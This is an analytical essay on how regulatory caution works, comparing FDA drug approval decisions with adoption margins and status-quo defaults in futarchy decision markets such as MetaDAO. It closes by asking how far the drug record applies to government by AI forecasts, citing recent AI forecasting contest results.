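Viscusi asked 91 American state judges to imagine running a drug company that had to choose between two versions of a drug. The old version killed one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new version was one in 150,000, but scientists' opinions ranged from zero to one in 50,000. Although the new version would probably kill fewer people, 57% of the judges chose the old one. Most of them said that a known risk would expose the company to less legal liability.

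The experiment shows how judges expect courts to treat companies, which may not be how FDA reviewers think. More direct evidence comes from a training course the economists ran for FDA officials in the early 1980s. They asked the officials why they were reluctant to act on their best estimate when a risk was uncertain. The officials' most common answer was that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide.

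#### Learning from use

If a patient will take a drug only once, an uncertain 1% risk is no worse than a known 1% risk. If the patient can switch later, the uncertain drug may be better. Suppose treatment A has a known 50% chance of keeping a patient healthy in any year. Treatment B's success rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, with every rate equally likely. A patient can try B and stay on it if it works, which raises its estimated success rate to 67%, or switch to A if it fails. The expected number of healthy years out of two is

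½ × (1 + 0.67) + ½ × (0 + 0.5) = 1.08

With A alone it is 1. The advantage almost disappears if doctors already know B well, because after 100 successes in 200 patients, one more success raises B's estimated success rate only to 50.2%. But a regulator has more reason than any one patient to value learning about a new drug, since that knowledge can help thousands of later patients.

This argument works only if doctors can tell whether the drug helped and the regulator acts on what they learn. Doctors often can't tell, as with the heart-rhythm drugs that killed patients without raising suspicion. The FDA has also been slow to act. *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation* (Carpenter, 2006) notes that the office that approved a drug also had authority over it afterwards, and had the least reason to reopen the decision. As of September 2004, companies had not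 started 68% of the 1,191 follow-up studies they had promised. When mistakes are hard to reverse, waiting for more evidence is more reasonable than the calculation suggests.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser also argue that if the FDA withdraws very few drugs, it is almost certainly too strict. Carpenter and Ting (2007) give a reason to doubt this. Companies decide what to submit based on how they expect the regulator to respond, so the number of mistakes depends partly on the quality of the applications. Few withdrawals could therefore mean that companies are submitting good drugs.

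### Carpenter's reputation theory

Carpenter agrees that the FDA wants to avoid visible mistakes, but he thinks it has a better reason than fear of bad press. In the Harvard Gazette's *Prying the lid off the FDA* (2002), he says that doctors who lose confidence in new drugs will prescribe older ones or choose surgery instead. A bad approval can therefore harm patients who never take the drug, by making their doctors distrust good drugs. In *What Should Be Clinicians’ Roles in Regulatory Assessment of Prospective Interventions’ Risks* (2023), Bhaskar and Carpenter apply the same idea to emergencies and argue that officials should consider how a fast approval would affect public trust.

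Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, turns the theory into a model of when to stop a review. As trials continue, the regulator sees harm accumulate:

observed harm = true rate of harm × time + random variation

Uncertainty about the true rate shrinks with the square root of time, so a regulator has to watch four times as long to halve it, and each extra month reduces it by less than the one before. Because approval is hard to reverse, the regulator waits even after the drug looks worth having. It approves once the benefit of approving exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of further information. Organised patients make waiting less attractive to the regulator, so it approves sooner.

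The model also predicts that large companies will get faster approvals even from a neutral regulator, because reviewers know these companies better and have less to find out. Many economists infer from large companies' faster approvals that these companies control the regulator, but the same pattern could arise without such control.

Carpenter tested the theory on FDA review times in the *American Journal of Political Science* (2002). After he adjusted for clinical differences, reviews were shorter for diseases that had more media coverage or a richer patient organisation. Changes in party control of Congress or the presidency seemed to make no difference. Asthma caused more deaths and hospital stays than arthritis, but the FDA approved arthritis drugs faster. Carpenter attributes this to arthritis patients being older, richer and more politically active.

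He also found that drugs for diseases with longer hospital stays were approved faster, so medical need mattered too. The link between patient groups' wealth and faster approval may not be entirely causal, because donors may give more when promising drugs are on the way. Still, if fear of blame were the whole explanation, a patient group's wealth should have had little effect.

Carpenter's theory is harder to test when he applies it to history, because he could attribute almost any decision to some group whose opinion mattered. We also can't tell from it whether the FDA is too strict. Robin Hanson makes this complaint about Carpenter's 2010 book *Reputation and Power* in his Overcoming Bias post *Regulator Status*, though he says he only skimmed the book.

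### AIDS activism

AIDS is the best test of the two explanations because its patients could see that they were waiting for drugs. Most were young, knew they were dying, and followed news of experimental drugs. Some smuggled unapproved drugs into the country. On 11 October 1988, activists held a protest called Seize Control of the FDA at the agency's headquarters. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that two weeks later the agency announced a faster approval process for HIV drugs.

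The protest can't have caused that change alone. Vice President George Bush's task force on deregulation had asked the FDA for faster procedures that summer, and the agency had approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in 1987 after a review of only 107 days. But activists had started campaigning before the protest, and the FDA changed much more than one rule. Kazman reports that it let patients import small amounts of unapproved drugs, let some take experimental drugs outside trials, and began accepting data from community clinics. In 1992 the agency introduced accelerated approval.

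Kazman thinks AIDS was an exception that gay political power made possible, and that a less organised group would have received far fewer drugs. Carpenter thinks the FDA was protecting its moral reputation. A former FDA employee who reviewed his book in the magazine Asterisk quotes his view that attacks from AIDS and cancer patients changed the agency much more than criticism of drug lag did. *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* quotes someone who says the FDA had been "protecting people to death" until HIV patients made it see the problem.

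Both explanations fit the events, but Friedman's comparison of the FDA to a cat does not. The FDA kept its legal powers and much of its staff, yet it got faster once the victims of delay could speak for themselves. Economists had been publishing estimates of deaths and lost drugs for 15 years with less effect.

### Pressure for speed

A company's investors, as well as patients, can draw attention to a delay and press for quick approval. In May 1987 an FDA advisory committee voted against TPA, a drug that dissolves clots in heart attack patients, because it wanted evidence that patients lived longer. Heart attack patients had not organised, but the *Wall Street Journal* published a series of critical articles and editorials. The FDA commissioner, Frank Young, dismissed the critics as stock speculators. The FDA approved the drug about six months after the vote.

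Deadlines attract the same attention. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter says that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in as a deadline approaches, and that the FDA fears they will criticize it for being late. In his model, doubling the penalty for lateness can more than quadruple the resulting error.

Industry fees are a less clear case. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that every 100 extra staff shortened reviews by 3.3 months. The amount of funding for staff mattered much more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers. At that rate, about 270 more staff would explain the entire fall in average approval time from 28 to 19 months after the user-fee law. This suggests that fees sped up approvals mainly by paying for reviewers, though they may also have made the agency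 more sympathetic to companies.

Sometimes pressure changes the decision as well as its timing. In 2016 Janet Woodcock overruled her own staff and approved Exondys for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease in boys, despite limited evidence that it worked. The boys' families had campaigned hard for approval.

Visible harm from an approved drug still damages the agency's reputation. According to Asterisk, 61% of Americans in 2000 thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective. By 2006, after the withdrawal of Vioxx, the share had fallen to 36%.

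#### Looser for drugs, stricter for vaccines

Makary and Prasad tightened approval requirements for some vaccines while loosening them for drugs. In May 2025 they announced that the FDA would want new placebo-controlled trials before approving COVID-19 vaccines for healthy people under 65. In February 2026 they made one trial the default requirement for drug approval, days after Prasad's vaccine centre refused to review Moderna's flu vaccine.

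A stricter standard for vaccines can be reasonable, because healthy people have less to gain from treatment than sick people. Fear of blame would also lead to a stricter standard, because a person who has a bad reaction to a vaccine knows about it, while nobody can tell who would have caught flu without one. But that fear does not explain why the same officials asked for less evidence about drugs, where they could also expect blame for a disaster.

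Politics is probably part of the reason. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., is a long-standing critic of vaccines, and Asterisk's reviewer describes political appointees overruling the agency's staff. Carpenter's finding that party control made no difference came from an earlier period and may no longer hold.

### When victims are visible

Regulators probably lean towards caution, but how far depends on whether people can see who suffers from delay. Patients put pressure on a regulator when they know they are ill, know that a drug exists and can find one another. People with AIDS and the families of boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy met all three conditions. A man who will have a heart attack next year does not know that he needs a drug to prevent it. Patients with pancreatic cancer know they are ill, but most die within a year or so, which leaves little time to campaign.

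Officials also accept more risk from a drug when the disease it treats is more serious. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that an FDA lawyer told Seidman thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. The FDA has since approved thalidomide for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, with strict precautions against pregnancy.

We should therefore expect regulators to be most over-cautious about preventive drugs and about drugs for diseases that kill quickly or whose patients are poor or scattered. Where patients are organised and desperate, the larger risk may be that regulators approve drugs that don't work. A written rule could lead to both errors if the people who set its threshold face the same pressures. Drug loss is the least visible harm, because patients cannot campaign for a drug that no company has developed.

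## What do adoption margins and status-quo defaults cost in a decision market?

An adoption margin reduces the potential gain from new policies more when forecasts are good than when they are poor. In the model below, a margin of 3 reduces that gain by two-thirds if forecasts are fairly accurate, but by only about a tenth if they are bad. Some working decision markets have used a margin of 3%. Like drug regulators, the people who run these markets get little evidence of what a rejected proposal would have done.

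### Rules in use

Decision markets already govern some decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are groups that manage shared money through software on a blockchain. Members hold tradable tokens, much like shares. Many DAOs decide by vote, but MetaDAO, which started on the Solana blockchain in November 2023, uses markets and treats the price of an organisation's token as the measure of welfare.

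Each proposal opens a pass market and a fail market, usually for three days. Trades in the pass market are void if the proposal fails, and trades in the fail market are void if it passes. When trading ends, the software compares the average prices. In an example from Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*, a member proposes to cut an organisation's reward payments by 70%, and the average pass price must be 3% above the average fail price for the proposal to pass. If the pass price were 5% above the fail price for two days and 4% below it on the third, the average lead would be 2%, and the proposal would fail.

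Bankless' *The Beauty of Futarchy* also gives a margin of 3%. But Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview* and Alea Research both describe the margin as a setting that each organisation chooses. A security audit by Neodyme mentions a margin without giving its size. In July 2026, Solana Compass' guide *MetaDAO* mentioned no margin and said that the higher price wins. So 3% is a well-documented example, but it may not be the current rule.

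A June 2026 buyout proposal would have met the 3% rule if the average prices were close to the final ones. A group holding about 65% of the circulating tokens of a project called Zinc proposed to buy out the other holders for $0.15 per token. According to Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's Futarchy Just Executed Its First Onchain Take-Private as ZKFG-008 Passes* (2026), the pass price ended at $0.1614, 4.5% above the fail price of $0.1545. A pass price above the offer is hard to explain as simply a forecast of holders' payout, unless traders expected the buyout to collapse or further payments to follow.

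In a 2026 disclosure, MetaDAO says that markets make all its decisions, but also that a group of key-holders can remove or cancel proposals if three of them sign.

### Other defaults

Other rules differ mainly in what happens when the two forecasts are close.

| Rule | A proposal takes effect if | If the forecasts are nearly equal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | the pass price is higher | the higher price wins |
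| 3% margin | the pass price is at least 3% higher | the status quo stays |
| Hanson's veto | the legislature passes it and the market does not forecast clear harm | the bill becomes law |
| Pass by default | the fail price is not above a set multiple of the pass price | the proposal passes |

Seer's *Futarchy Markets* describes a simple comparison for organisations on another blockchain, Gnosis Chain. Hanson has suggested a veto, a milder version of futarchy, as an early step. The legislature would still pass bills as it does now, but a bill could not become law if the market forecast of national welfare was clearly lower with the bill than without it. Under full futarchy, the forecast would have to be clearly higher with the bill for it to become law.

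The idea of passing proposals by default comes from *Futarchy*, an essay about MetaDAO. It argues that markets are better at stopping bad proposals than at choosing good ones. Someone who wants a harmful proposal to pass has to keep buying in the pass market to hold the price up, and every holder who objects can sell to that buyer at a good price. If the proposal passes, the sellers avoid the loss, and if it fails, they keep their tokens. But a trader who likes a good proposal can buy the token on the open market, and gains little by bidding up the pass price.

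That argument is only partly right, because traders can also widen the gap by selling in the fail market. But they have little reason to if they expect the proposal to pass, since those trades would then be void. MetaDAO co-founder Kollan House has reached a similar view from experience. In an interview reported in Solana Compass' *How MetaDAO Became Solana's Breakout Token Launchpad*, he described the markets as better at preventing catastrophic decisions than at fine-tuning complicated strategies.

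### Why organisers want a margin

Margins can keep trivial proposals off the agenda. *Practical Futarchy Setup*, an online discussion, considers a rule that the price if accepted must exceed the price if denied by a factor of 1 + α, where α is the margin. One participant worries that people will win the right to propose something and then submit bland ideas that are sure to pass but hardly matter. Each proposal uses up traders' time and money, so a margin that excludes such ideas can be worthwhile.

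A margin also makes it more expensive to buy a decision. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, an essay on a blockchain research forum, gives an example with a 2% margin in which a member asks for $1 million of the organisation's money for consulting work it doesn't need. The token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1.00 if it failed. To get the proposal adopted, the member has to hold the pass price at $1.02, overpaying by $0.04 for each token that sceptics sell. If they sell 10 million tokens, the fraud costs the member $400,000 but brings in $1 million.

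Without a margin, the member would only have to hold the price at $1.00, and the fraud would cost $200,000. So the margin doubles the cost but doesn't stop the fraud. Raising the cost to $1 million with the same number of sellers would require an 8% margin, which would also block every honest proposal worth less than 8% of the organisation's value.

A firm can also beat a margin by making a threat. In another of the essay's examples, a firm asks for a $500,000 grant that is worth $100,000 to the organisation. The pass price is $0.99. The firm threatens to withdraw its services if it doesn't get the money, which lowers the fail price from $1.00 to $0.965. The pass price is now 2.6% higher than the fail price, and the proposal passes. A 3% margin would stop this threat, but not one from a firm that could do slightly more damage. The essay concludes that human reviewers have to reject such proposals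 before trading starts, and concedes that they could abuse this power.

### A model of the margin

The third purpose of a margin is to allow for errors in the forecast. How large the margin should be depends on how bad those errors are. We illustrate this with a simple model of our own, using inputs we chose rather than estimated from real proposals.

Suppose the true effects of proposals follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2, where one unit could be 1% of welfare. The average proposal would do harm, but about 31% would do good. Each proposal's raw forecast is its true effect plus an independent random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. A proposal passes if its raw forecast is above the margin, m.

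A high forecast is usually partly luck, because proposals with favourable errors get higher forecasts. If the raw forecast is F, the best estimate of the true effect is

expected effect = −1 + [4 ÷ (4 + s²)] × (F + 1)

where 4 is the square of the standard deviation of true effects. Take a proposal with a raw forecast of 1. If s is 1, the fraction in the formula is 0.8 and the expected effect is +0.6. If s is 4, the fraction is 0.2 and the expected effect is −0.6, so a government that trusted the forecast would expect a gain and on average suffer a loss.

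A proposal is worth adopting if its expected effect is above zero. Solving for F gives

best margin = s² ÷ 4

which is 0.25 when s is 1 and 4 when s is 4.

The average gain per proposal, counting a refusal as zero, is

gain = (4 ÷ v) × φ(a) − [1 − Φ(a)]

with v = √(4 + s²) and a = (m + 1) ÷ v. Here φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and 1 − Φ(a) is the area to the right of a, which equals the share of proposals that pass. With s = 1 and m = 0.25, v is 2.236 and a is 0.559. The gain is then 1.789 × 0.341 − 0.288, or 0.322. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

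| Margin, m | Perfect forecasts (s = 0) | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.357 | −0.336 | −0.321 | −0.350 |
| 0 | 0.396 | 0.318 | 0.168 | −0.064 |
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.293 | 0.200 | −0.004 |
| 3 | 0.085 | 0.107 | 0.129 | 0.054 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.059 |
| Best margin | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| Share of the best gain lost if m = 3 | 78% | 67% | 35% | 9% |

With good forecasts (s = 1), a margin of 3 gains 0.107 per proposal, compared with 0.322 at the best margin. It rejects 88% of the proposals that would do good, while the best margin rejects 24%. A margin of 1 loses only about a tenth of the best margin's gain.

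With poor forecasts (s = 4), the danger is too small a margin. Adopting every proposal with a positive forecast loses 0.064 per proposal, which is worse than never changing anything. A margin of 3 gains 0.054, almost as much as the best possible 0.059. But even the best rule gains less than a fifth of what good forecasts make possible, so improving the forecasts would help far more than adjusting the margin.

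If the margin stays at 3, though, better forecasts can reduce the gain, which is 0.129 when s is 2 but only 0.085 when forecasts are perfect. Most good proposals in this model are worth less than 3, so they are adopted only when random error raises their forecast value above the margin. A government that improves its forecasts therefore has to lower its margin to get the benefit.

### Forecasts that already allow for error

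The best margin is so large at s = 4 because the model uses raw forecasts. Someone could instead use the formula above to convert each forecast into an expected effect and publish that. The published forecasts would then be calibrated, meaning that proposals with a forecast of 2 raise welfare by 2 on average.

With calibrated forecasts, the margin should equal only the cost of changing policy, such as the expense of retraining staff and rewriting contracts. If changing policy costs nothing, any positive forecast is good enough, however uncertain it is. If it costs c, the government should adopt a proposal when the calibrated forecast is above c. The equivalent rule for raw forecasts is

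best margin on a raw forecast = c + (c + 1) × s² ÷ 4

With a cost of 0.5, this gives 0.875 when s is 1 and 6.5 when s is 4, but the margin on the calibrated forecast is 0.5 in both cases.

Adding a safety margin to a calibrated forecast counts the same doubt twice. With s = 1, a margin of 3 on the calibrated forecast reduces the gain to 0.046, about a seventh of the maximum. With s = 4, only about four proposals in a million would pass the same margin.

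In theory, market prices should already be close to calibrated. A trader who pays the full raw forecast for every exciting proposal will lose money on average, and more careful traders can profit by selling to them. If markets worked this well, a 3% margin would be hard to justify except where changing policy costs that much or where small proposals overload the market.

Conditional prices can be manipulated, and they can also measure the wrong thing. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* gives the example of a $600,000 advertising campaign that would be worth $1.2 million if a major exchange joined in and $100,000 otherwise. The exchange has a 20% chance of joining, so the campaign loses $280,000 on average and the organisation should refuse it.

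But suppose the exchange announces its decision while the market is still open. Traders know that the proposal will probably pass only if the exchange joins, so the price in the pass market mostly reflects the case where the campaign gains $600,000. In the example, that gain is worth 2% of the token price, enough to meet the margin before anyone knows what the exchange will do. The traders have priced the token correctly, but the price doesn't show whether the organisation should approve the campaign now. A larger margin would block this proposal along with many good ones. Requiring the proposer to settle such details before trading starts would address the problem directly.

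Hanson, who advises MetaDAO, has suggested replacing the simple comparison of average prices with a statistical test based on Brownian motion, a model of random movement. Such a test could measure the gap against the prices' random movements, and so require a smaller lead in a calm market. That would be better than using one fixed margin for every proposal. The test would correct for noise in trading, but not for errors that all the traders share, because a price can be steady and still wrong.

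### When passing by default makes sense

In the model, adopting every proposal unless its forecast is below −3 loses 0.336 per proposal when s is 1, because the rule accepts 81% of proposals and the average proposal does harm. Adopting proposals by default would be a serious mistake for an organisation where anyone can submit anything.

Hanson's veto would apply to a different set of proposals, those a legislature had already passed. Suppose this screening raises the average effect to +0.75 and forecasts are poor, with s = 4. The best cut-off is then exactly −3. Blocking only proposals with forecasts below −3 gains 0.85 per proposal, compared with 0.75 for adopting everything and 0.54 for requiring a forecast above 3. When forecasts are poor, the market adds little to what the legislature already knew, so it should overrule the legislature only when the forecast is very bad.

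Good forecasts remove the case for such a lenient rule. If s is 1, a cut-off of −3 is right only when the average proposal has an effect of +12, six times the standard deviation of the true effects. A government choosing between a status-quo default and a pass default therefore needs an estimate of how good its proposals usually are. A default of no is sensible for ideas that nobody has checked, but it rejects too many good proposals once a competent body has removed the bad ones.

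### Small improvements

A margin set as a percentage of total welfare can block small proposals however good their returns. Suppose an organisation is worth $100 million. A project that costs $100,000 and returns $1 million would raise its value by 0.9%, so a 3% margin would block it despite the tenfold return. With the same margin, in an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, a law would have to add about $900 billion a year to pass.

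Blockworks also points out that traders do not expect a change of mascot to affect an organisation's token price, so the market can't usefully decide it. The effect of a small decision is too slight to distinguish from ordinary price movements, with or without an adoption margin.

One response is to combine proposals. Three ideas worth 1.5% each would fail separately but pass together at 4.5%. The package would still pass, at 3.5%, if it included a fourth idea that lowered welfare by 1%. So a large margin encourages people to bundle bad measures with good ones. A better solution is to let the market judge only large decisions and leave small ones to officials with a budget and a narrower measure of success.

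### Delay and repeated attempts

A refused proposal can return, in which case the cost is the benefit lost while waiting. If a policy is worth b a year and the rule holds it back for L years,

cost of delay = b × L

A policy worth $2 billion a year that passes three years late has cost $6 billion.

A larger margin can make a good policy wait longer. In the model, if a policy has a true effect of 2 and s is 1, it passes a margin of 3 only when the forecast error is above +1, which has a 16% chance. If its supporters try once a year and each forecast has an independent error, they will wait an average of 5.3 years after the first attempt. With a margin of 0.25, the policy has a 96% chance of passing the first time. The wait could be much longer if the same mistaken belief lowers the forecast every year.

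Repeated attempts are also the best reason for keeping some margin. A policy with a true effect of −1 has about an 11% chance of passing a margin of 0.25 on one attempt, and a 67% chance of passing at least once in ten. With a margin of 3, the chance over ten attempts is about 0.03%. But a government could instead limit how often people resubmit a proposal, or combine the evidence from all the attempts. Either would deal with harmful policies that pass by luck without holding back good ones.

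The buyout of Zinc's token holders took three attempts, though the delay had little to do with an adoption margin. The market approved the first version, but it was never carried out, partly because it did not ensure that the money would be available. Zinc opposed the second. The third passed 11 days after the first was created. The delay produced a better proposal, with clearer terms and an account to hold the money.

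Margins also delay the repeal of bad policies, because a repeal has to beat the status quo by the same margin as any other proposal, even if nobody would choose the existing policy today. If a harmful law has an effect of −2, repealing it is worth 2. With a margin of 3 and good forecasts, each attempt at repeal has only a 16% chance of passing.

### Evidence from close votes

*Distributed governance and value creation in decentralized autonomous organizations* (2025) offers some empirical evidence about proposals near the approval threshold. Lo Monaco, Momtaz and Vismara tested whether passing a proposal raised the token's price, using 26,363 proposals that token holders voted on in 457 DAOs between August 2020 and March 2024. The DAOs used ordinary majority votes, not decision markets.

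The researchers used a regression discontinuity design because better organisations may make better proposals, which would make a simple comparison of passed and failed proposals misleading. They fitted one curve to the token's return on the day of the vote for proposals that failed and another for proposals that passed, then measured the jump between the curves at 50% support. A proposal with 51% support should be much like one with 49%, except that it takes effect.

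The jump was 4.7%. Its standard error implies a 95% range of about 1.6% to 7.7%. The jump was 4.3% when the researchers looked only at votes within five percentage points of the line, and 4.2% when they left out the crypto boom and crash of 2021–22. Similar research on close shareholder votes in companies found a rise of 1.3%. Lo Monaco and colleagues say the difference is partly because software often carries out a DAO's decision automatically, while company managers can ignore many shareholder votes. The jump was larger where more people voted and where ownership was more equal.

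The comparison works even if traders partly expected each result. If they gave a proposal an even chance of passing, the price already included half its effect. Passing would add the other half and failing would remove the first half, so the difference between the two resulting prices is the whole effect.

#### What the study implies about margins

At the best threshold, a proposal that barely passes should be worth no more than the cost of the change. If it is worth 4.7%, proposals that barely fail probably would have been valuable too, and the organisation is rejecting too many. Taken at face value, the study suggests that a simple majority was too strict in these DAOs, and that requiring a larger majority would have cost their members money.

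I would not put much weight on the exact figure. Only about 3,400 of the proposals failed, and at least three-quarters of all proposals had no votes against them, so there were few close votes to estimate from. The median proposal received four votes. The estimate uses flexible curves, which can bend sharply near the edge of the data when data are thin, and the result was less statistically significant with some other curves. A 4.7% rise in a day is also large for a decision with so few voters.

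The study is even weaker evidence on whether a 3% margin in a decision market is too high. A vote counts the tokens on each side, while a decision market measures how much traders expect to gain. A proposal could have 51% support and a forecast gain of 10%, or 90% support and a forecast gain of 0.1%. The result also applies only near the 50% line, so it cannot show what would have happened if proposals that almost everyone rejected had passed.

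When a proposal in a decision market just misses a 3% margin, traders expect it to add nearly 3%, so rejecting it forgoes almost that much if they are right. Repeating the study at that threshold with same-day prices would mostly measure the same expectation again. A useful test would compare many proposals that just passed with many that just failed, using results such as revenue or token returns a year or more later.

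### The missing record of refused proposals

After each decision, people can check only one of the traders' two forecasts. If a proposal passes, they can compare later welfare with the pass forecast. If it fails, they can check the fail forecast, but they never find out what the proposal would have done. The pass market's trades are then void, so nobody makes or loses money on them.

In October 2025 two venture capital firms proposed to buy $6 million of new MetaDAO tokens at $4.08 each, 30% to 40% below the market price. The proposal failed in the decision market. According to The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*, the sale would have diluted existing holders by 7% to 8%. At a discount of about 35%, that would have lowered the value of their tokens by roughly 2.5%, so the deal would have been worthwhile only if the firms' money and contacts added more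 than that. Traders evidently doubted it. They may well have been right, but the token's later price can't show whether they were, because the sale never happened.

Another proposal that MetaDAO rejected, to build a site called Futard.io for launching joke currencies, was among its most heavily traded. Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* treats it as a good case study of how the market works. The heavy trading shows that people cared about the decision, but not that rejecting the proposal was right.

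The record of adopted policies is also imperfect, because nobody sees what would have happened without them. But people can compare welfare before and after a policy is adopted. And, as with drugs, people hurt by a policy are more likely to complain than people who would have benefited from one that wasn't adopted.

This imbalance can make a bad margin look like a good one. In the model with good forecasts, about one in five proposals that pass the best margin is harmful, and the average adopted proposal adds 1.1. With a margin of 3, only about one in 500 is harmful, and the average adopted proposal adds 2.9. Anyone who judged the two rules by their adopted policies would prefer the margin of 3, although it gives up two-thirds of the total gain. A government whose adopted policies are almost never harmful should therefore suspect that its margin is too high.

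#### Adopting some proposals at random

The surest way to build the missing record is to decide a few cases at random. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes a way to do this that would also make conditional prices more reliable. A lottery would select a few proposals for the organisation to adopt or refuse at random, and traders would be paid according to the result. For the rest, the organisation would follow the market's recommendation and cancel all the trades. Traders could then make money only in cases where adoption was unrelated to the proposal's quality, so they would have to forecast its real effect. Some proposals that the market recommended against would also take effect, and people could see what happened.

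The loss depends on how many decisions the organisation leaves to chance. In the model with s = 1, tossing a coin for 5% of proposals would lower the average gain by 0.041, or about 13%. For 1% of proposals, the loss would be under 3%. Both losses are much smaller than the two-thirds lost through a margin of 3, so even an experiment with a large loss could be worth running if it persuaded the organisation to lower the margin.

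But learning would be slow. If welfare varies by 10 units for unrelated reasons, it takes about 400 random adoptions to estimate the average effect to within one unit either way. A DAO with hundreds of small proposals might manage that, but a national government would not. Few voters would accept a law that was passed at random when market prices predict it will do harm.

A government could limit the lottery to proposals that fall just short of the margin. Their results would show whether the margin is too high, and they have the best expected effects of the proposals it rejects. In the model with s = 1, a proposal with a raw forecast of 2 has an expected effect of +1.4, so adopting it at random would be a gain on average. Where a policy can work locally, the government could also try it in randomly chosen towns and compare them with the others, which would give many more results per proposal.

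## How far does the drug record apply to government by AI forecasts?

The drug record gives a government reason to suspect that its adoption margin will be too high, but the record can't show what the margin should be. Some differences between policies and drugs raise the best margin, and others lower it. AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as skilled people do, but there is much less evidence on how well they predict the effects of a policy. No country makes its laws from such forecasts yet, so the comparisons with drugs below are inferences. The figures on AI accuracy come from published tests.

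### How policies differ from drugs

#### People can refuse a drug

When the FDA approves a drug, patients and doctors still decide whether to use it, while a tax or a ban applies to everyone. Suppose a measure gives 40% of people a gain of 3 and the other 60% a loss of 2. If people know which group they are in and can opt out, the average gain across the whole population is 1.2. If the measure binds everyone, the average is zero.

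This is a reason for a slightly larger margin for binding policies. A good forecast for the binding version would already be zero, so an extra margin makes sense only if the welfare measure leaves out some of the losses or the value people place on choosing for themselves. Drug approval is a close comparison for policies that only give permission, such as a law that lets people build taller houses.

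#### Some policies are hard to undo

Regulators can withdraw a drug, but a government can't easily reverse a treaty or rebuild a district it has demolished. Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of adding 3 a year and a 40% chance of subtracting 3, and that one year's experience shows which. The expected gain over ten years depends on what the government can do next:

- If it can repeal a bad policy after a year, the gain is 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 3, or 16.8.
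- If the policy is permanent, the gain is 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 30, or 6.
- If it waits a year and learns the answer from another country, the gain is 0.6 × 27, or 16.2.

A permanent policy with a good forecast can therefore be worth postponing, but only if waiting provides new information. Otherwise, waiting a year loses the benefit the policy would have produced in that time.

If repeal is easy, the margin could be negative. With a 20% chance of success, the same policy would be expected to lose 1.8 in its first year but gain 3.6 over ten years. That gain depends on the government repealing the policy if it fails. The FDA took nearly four years to revoke Avastin's approval for breast cancer, and a repeal may itself have to beat an adoption margin. Rejecting a policy can also cause irreversible harm, for example if a city rejects a flood barrier and then floods.

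#### Policy failures can spread

A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, while a bad banking law can put people out of work even if they have never borrowed money. Suppose a policy normally gains 1 but has a small chance of losing 100. On average, the policy gains about 0.5 if that chance is 0.5%, but loses about 0.5 if it is 1.5%. Disasters are so rare that a forecaster would struggle to tell these two cases apart.

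This is a reason for a larger margin when a policy could cause a disaster, but also for a smaller margin when a policy could prevent one, as the COVID-19 vaccines showed.

#### A market can close in days

Most of the wait for a drug comes from trials that take years, and a strict rule delays even the drugs that pass. MetaDAO's markets usually trade for three days, and a strict margin need not delay the policies that meet it. Considering delay alone, a government can therefore use a somewhat larger margin.

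But those years of trials also produce evidence. Adopting a policy after three days of trading is more like approving a drug after asking experts to guess how its trial would turn out. If the forecasts aren't already adjusted for their uncertainty, that is another reason to require a larger margin.

#### Refused policies may leave no comparison

Wardell could show what American patients were missing by comparing them with British patients, who had the drugs. A country that rejects a national policy may have no similar country that adopted it to compare itself with. That would make an excessive margin hard to detect, so it is safer to start with a small margin and raise it if adopted policies often fail.

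The problem is less serious for policies that states or towns can adopt separately. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt 2026) collected recent economic studies, including one of school phone bans and one of limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. Both estimated the policy's effects by comparing changes in groups that faced it with changes in groups that did not.

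#### A high bar discourages proposals

People will prepare a proposal if their chance of success, multiplied by what they would gain, exceeds the cost. Suppose preparation costs $200,000. A charity values a general reform at $1 million, while an industry would gain $100 million from a subsidy. If a larger margin cuts each proposal's chance of passing from 50% to 10%, the charity's expected gain falls to $100,000 and it gives up, while the industry still expects $10 million and carries on.

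A drug company earns money from a successful drug, but someone who proposes a good law seldom gets paid for it. A high margin may therefore discourage public-spirited proposals more than self-interested ones, which is a reason to set a smaller one. A high margin would also deter some bad proposals, as strict approval deters some bad drugs, but mainly those whose backers have little to gain.

### How accurate are AI forecasters?

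On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus is a website that runs forecasting competitions on subjects such as oil prices and new laws. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the contest covered only about four months.

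In an earlier contest with stronger human opponents, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of leading bots on 99 questions about the first months of 2026. The professionals scored 1.25 points higher on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They had led by 20 points in the previous contest, in 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually.

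The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports similar progress on the institute's own benchmark. Several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable there from superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

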